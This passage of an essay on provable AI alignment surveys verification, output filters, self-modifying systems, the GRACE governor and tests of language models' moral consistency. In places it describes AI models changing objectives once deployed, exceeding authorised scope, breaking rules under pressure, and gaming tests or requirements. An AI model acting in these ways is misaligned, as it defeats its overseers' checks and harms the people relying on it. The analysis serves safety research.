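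*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying version of the problem, in which a large enough model could implement the intended objective during training and then switch to another in deployment. The paper distinguishes outer alignment, which means specifying the right objective, from inner alignment, which means the system implements it. Outer alignment corresponds roughly to premise 1 and inner alignment to premise 4.

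An agent can fail to select a compliant action even when compliance looks easy. It can nearly always stay within its authority, if only by stopping. Yet Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

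When a problem is small enough for a linear program, selecting a compliant policy is easy because the program returns one and an engineer installs it. The strongest proposals for alignment by construction try to do something similar for systems too large for this method, by proving facts about the finished system instead of relying on its training.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general scheme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

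The scheme still depends on premises 1 and 2, but critics can examine the first by reading the specification and the second by testing the world model's predictions. The verifier deals with premise 4 because its proof applies to the designers' actual system, however they trained it. A system that passes verification is itself an example of a compliant policy, so premise 3 needs no separate proof.

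Verifying a policy is easy for a robot with few states. Once the policy is fixed, the expected numbers of injuries satisfy a system of linear equations, one for each state, so a robot with thirty states needs thirty equations. The check is equally reliable wherever the policy comes from, even if it comes from a neural network that nobody understands.

If the permitted set is empty, a sound verifier correctly rejects every candidate, and the designers have nothing to deploy. They may not realise that the specification is impossible, because a verifier can also reject a compliant system when it cannot find a proof. Even after a long series of rejections, they would need a certificate of infeasibility to know. Deploying nothing can itself break a duty, just as refusing can.

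The obvious objection is that nobody can write an accurate mathematical model of a hospital or a city, or specify "harm" well enough for a proof. One reply is to start with narrow systems, such as the controller of a water tank, where engineers already know the relevant physics. Another is that AI systems could help people write the models and find the proofs. A small, trusted program can check a proof, so the system that found it need not be trustworthy. This second reply works less well for models and specifications, because no program can check whether a definition of harm matches what people mean by it.

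### Building from proven operations

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a verifier that works for every AI system. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never produces an unacceptable output" is such a property, so the alignment of arbitrary programs is undecidable.

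Melo and colleagues explain the idea with a program designed to defeat the verifier. The program runs the verifier on a copy of its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the program produces an unacceptable output. If the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only acceptable outputs. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so no verifier can be right about every program.

The theorem leaves open whether designers can prove that a particular program is aligned. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment to follow from a system's architecture. Designers would start with a finite set of components and operations, and prove that each has the desired property and that combining them preserves it. Any of the infinitely many systems built from this set would then have the property too.

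How well this works depends on the property. If each of the robot's basic manoeuvres is certain to injure nobody and always leaves the robot somewhere from which it can begin another proven manoeuvre, then any sequence of them is safe. But the property "has at most a 0.001 chance of injuring someone" does not carry over to sequences, because a thousand independent manoeuvres that each meet this limit can together have a 63% chance of injuring someone. "Breaks no promise" does not carry over either, as the robot's clashing promises to the bakery and the school showed.

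Their simplest construction is a filter. A judge function $J(i,o)$ returns "true" if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$. A neural network produces an output, and the system evaluates $J$ on it. If $J$ returns "false", the system returns a substitute output for which $J$ returns "true". As long as the network and $J$ always halt, the system returns an output that passes $J$ on every input, whatever the network has learned.

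Melo and colleagues assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. If the judge enforced both "deliver the medicine" and "never risk injury", it would reject everything the robot could do, and the filter would have nothing to return. Even when an acceptable output exists, the system has to find it. It could try outputs one by one until the judge approved, but this might take far too long.

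The filter also checks outputs one at a time, so it has the same weakness as an ethical governor. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. A language model that has to stop after a fixed number of words always finishes. But if a programmer puts it in a loop to make an agent, the agent may run forever, and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, with few enough final states, perhaps 32, for experts to examine each one carefully. Those states would have to be compliant as well, since a robot that shuts down in the middle of a busy road endangers people.

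Melo and colleagues state that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned. A designer could use the same method to build a provably misaligned system. A decidable question may also still be impractical to answer. If a network's input is $L$ bits long, checking every input takes $2^L$ runs. For an input of 80 bits, or ten characters of plain text, a computer doing a billion billion runs a second would take two weeks. Each additional character would multiply the time by 256.

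One way around this is to verify only the filter, not the network. The judge then has to be simple enough to trust. A judge that looks for a home address in a message might be simple enough, but one that detects deception might need to be as sophisticated as the network it supervises.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate applies to the system the designers checked, but premise 5 says the agent will keep complying afterward. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to Melo and colleagues on this point in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper defines a general AI as one that can run any program and rewrite its own code without limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could in principle check one finite system at one moment, though the work might be intractable, but a system that rewrites itself becomes a different system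 from the one checked.

Let $\Phi$ be the rule that turns the present program into the next one. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after $\Phi$ changes it, because Rice's theorem also covers the property of staying safe under $\Phi$. The paper argues that appointing a second AI as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be equally general, and somebody would have to verify the supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

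This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which concerns arbitrary rules of self-modification. A designer can choose the rule. Suppose the delivery robot learns new routes every night but cannot alter a filter that blocks any turn towards the market. Its behaviour keeps changing, yet the proof that it stays out of the market remains valid. Alternatively, the robot could adopt only changes that come with a proof that the new version complies. It would reject some harmless improvements that nobody had proved safe, but it would never adopt a change that broke the specification in the model.

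Gumbau Mezquita discusses such measures, including shields and proof-carrying code, and reasonably regards them as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. How much the loss of generality matters depends on what the designer needs. The objection has less force for a delivery robot, which needs very little generality, than for a company that wants a system able to redesign any part of itself.

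### GRACE

Guaranteed safe AI needs a specification. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a way to write an ethical specification and revise it when it turns out to be wrong. They object to agents that combine task and morality in a single opaque policy, because people cannot challenge or verify the moral part separately.

GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) divides the agent into three modules. A moral module uses logic to work out which types of action, such as "report a risk of harm", are permissible. A decision-making module, which can be almost any existing AI agent, chooses the concrete action that best serves the task. A guard blocks that action unless it fits a permitted type.

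Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The privacy rule applies to the patient's location, and the assistant cannot call for effective help without disclosing it, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser then objects that the assistant should have reported the danger. The moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above every rule that applied in this case, including the privacy rule.

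Next, a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with the patient's wish. The system has no ranking between the rule about reporting danger and the rule about wishes, because the second rule did not apply in the earlier case. The moral module therefore permits both options and leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the decision-making module, which was supposed to handle the task. That module may consider the real risk to the patient, but also its own task.

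A conflict between rules does not empty the permitted set in GRACE, because the agent may follow either rule. The agent can still be unable to carry out any option in the set. If the only permitted option is to report the danger and the phone line is dead, the agent has no permitted action available. The guard can reject a proposal and ask for another, or suggest an alternative itself, but neither will produce a permitted action that the agent can carry out. The designer has to provide a fallback and decide whether it is morally acceptable.

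An empty list can also mean either that no duty applies or that the agent cannot fulfil any of its duties, and any implementation has to distinguish the two. If a patient writes only "Good morning", no rule applies and the moral module derives no duties. The guard approves an action if it fits some permitted type, so on a literal reading it would block even a friendly reply. Presumably it is meant to allow one.

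Jahn and colleagues consider hard guarantees about the decision-making module difficult or impossible, because advanced agents rely partly on neural networks. The guard can be more rigorous, but in some applications even its check will be only probabilistic. Two proof-of-concept implementations exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but a full evaluation has not yet been done.

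The example also shows that GRACE corrects its rules after mistakes, since the assistant learned to report danger only after it had failed to help a patient. Such corrections are valuable because they make premise 1 easier to repair, but a system that depends on them is not aligned by construction.

### Large models

A large language model with fixed settings is a policy in the technical sense, because it assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. An MDP also needs states, the effects of each output on the world, and moral rewards, and nobody has written these down. The states alone would be too numerous to handle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, whereas the apple-gathering game that was too large for exact embedding had about $10^{64}$ states.

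Designers could simplify this by treating all texts that describe the same moral situation as a single state in the theorems, but only if the model acts the same way however the situation is worded. Recent evidence suggests that models often do not.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three simulated dilemmas:

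- An agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review before intervening.
- A support agent can sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the price.
- A financial company's agent can answer a question about data policies directly or refer the customer to a web page, as the company prefers.

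Each dilemma had five levels of severity and five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same. The researchers ran each combination 100 times. Changing only the wording at a single level of severity shifted the rate at which a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Good results in one scenario did not predict good results in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall coherence, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

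Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models do not yet behave coherently enough to be called aligned or misaligned. This is too strong for moral constraints, because both options in these dilemmas were meant to be defensible. A model that switched between them might still have complied with every reasonable constraint, as the delivery robot does when it draws lots. Unstable behaviour is a problem for prediction and for fairness between customers, but it does not always violate a moral constraint.

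In a part of the experiment more relevant to compliance, the researchers added information that made one option clearly right, because everyone affected preferred it and everyone in authority allowed it. In the data-policy scenario, GPT-5.4 then chose the right option every time, although its behaviour in the original dilemma had been erratic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been very consistent in the original dilemma but chose the right option only about 72% of the time once the information was added. In some runs it still chose to give the customer details from internal documents, even though the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online.

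The experiment covered only three scripted scenarios with one decision each, and the models it tested are older than the leading ones of autumn 2026. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations that fit the results equally well. Each model may have an underlying moral policy that irrelevant wording disturbs, in which case better training could make the policy more stable. Or the models may have no such policy and only respond to the wording, in which case designers would have to rely on restrictions around the model.

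Settings matter as well as wording. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. In an insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at temperature 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature tested. A certificate for a model would therefore have to cover its settings too, and an operator who changed them would need a new certificate.

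The theorems are more useful for the tools that a large model controls. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. The state could consist of the amount already spent, the invoices outstanding and the approvals received. A designer can model this as a small MDP, check that a compliant policy exists, and put a shield between the agent and the bank. The shield would prevent unauthorised payments however the model was trained. It would not stop the agent from sending a supplier a misleading email, because the MDP does not represent whether an email is misleading.

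### What a proof of infeasibility establishes

A feasibility proof needs four more premises before it supports any conclusion about a real agent's morality, while an infeasibility proof needs only premise 2. If the model is right and no policy in it meets the specification, no training algorithm, amount of data or network size can produce an agent that does, because training can only produce a policy.

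For the original delivery robot, every policy satisfies the inequality value ≤ 5 + 30 × risk, so nobody can train the robot to earn 7 points at a risk of 0.05. If a developer reports this result and the measurements are sound, the model must be wrong, perhaps because somebody has opened a bypass.

A proof that compliance is impossible must cover the kind of policy the agent could have. A proof that no deterministic policy complies does not rule out a randomised one. Rice's theorem does not show that compliance is impossible either. It limits what a universal verifier can determine about programs, many of which may be safe.

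Proofs of feasibility and infeasibility are also vulnerable to different mistakes in the model. If the model omits a hazard, such as a blind corner, a policy that complies in the model may be dangerous in the world. A proof of infeasibility would still hold, because an extra hazard can only make compliance harder. If the model omits an option, such as the drone that let the uncrewed ship meet both its duties, a specification that is infeasible in the model may be achievable in the world. A proof of feasibility would still hold, because an extra option does not remove the compliant policy the designer has already found.

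A careful designer can therefore use a harsh model, with many hazards and few options, to try to prove that compliance is possible, and a generous model, with few hazards and every option anyone can think of, to try to prove that it is impossible. If a specification is infeasible even in the generous model, the designer has good reason to abandon it before spending money on training.

This kind of proof can work for large models too, because it only has to cover the part of the problem that causes the conflict. Suppose a company requires its AI assistant to answer every customer within one minute, but also requires a person to approve each answer first, which takes at least five minutes. No assistant can follow both rules, and the company can know this without listing the assistant's states or understanding its training.

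When a system is unrealizable, Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider its moral implications and then, if it is safe, extend the model or adjust the ethical requirements. The company could speed up its approvals or allow more time for an answer. If the company instead trained the assistant harder on both rules, the assistant might learn to send an empty acknowledgement within a minute and count it as an answer, much as coding agents passed impossible tests by breaking the rules.
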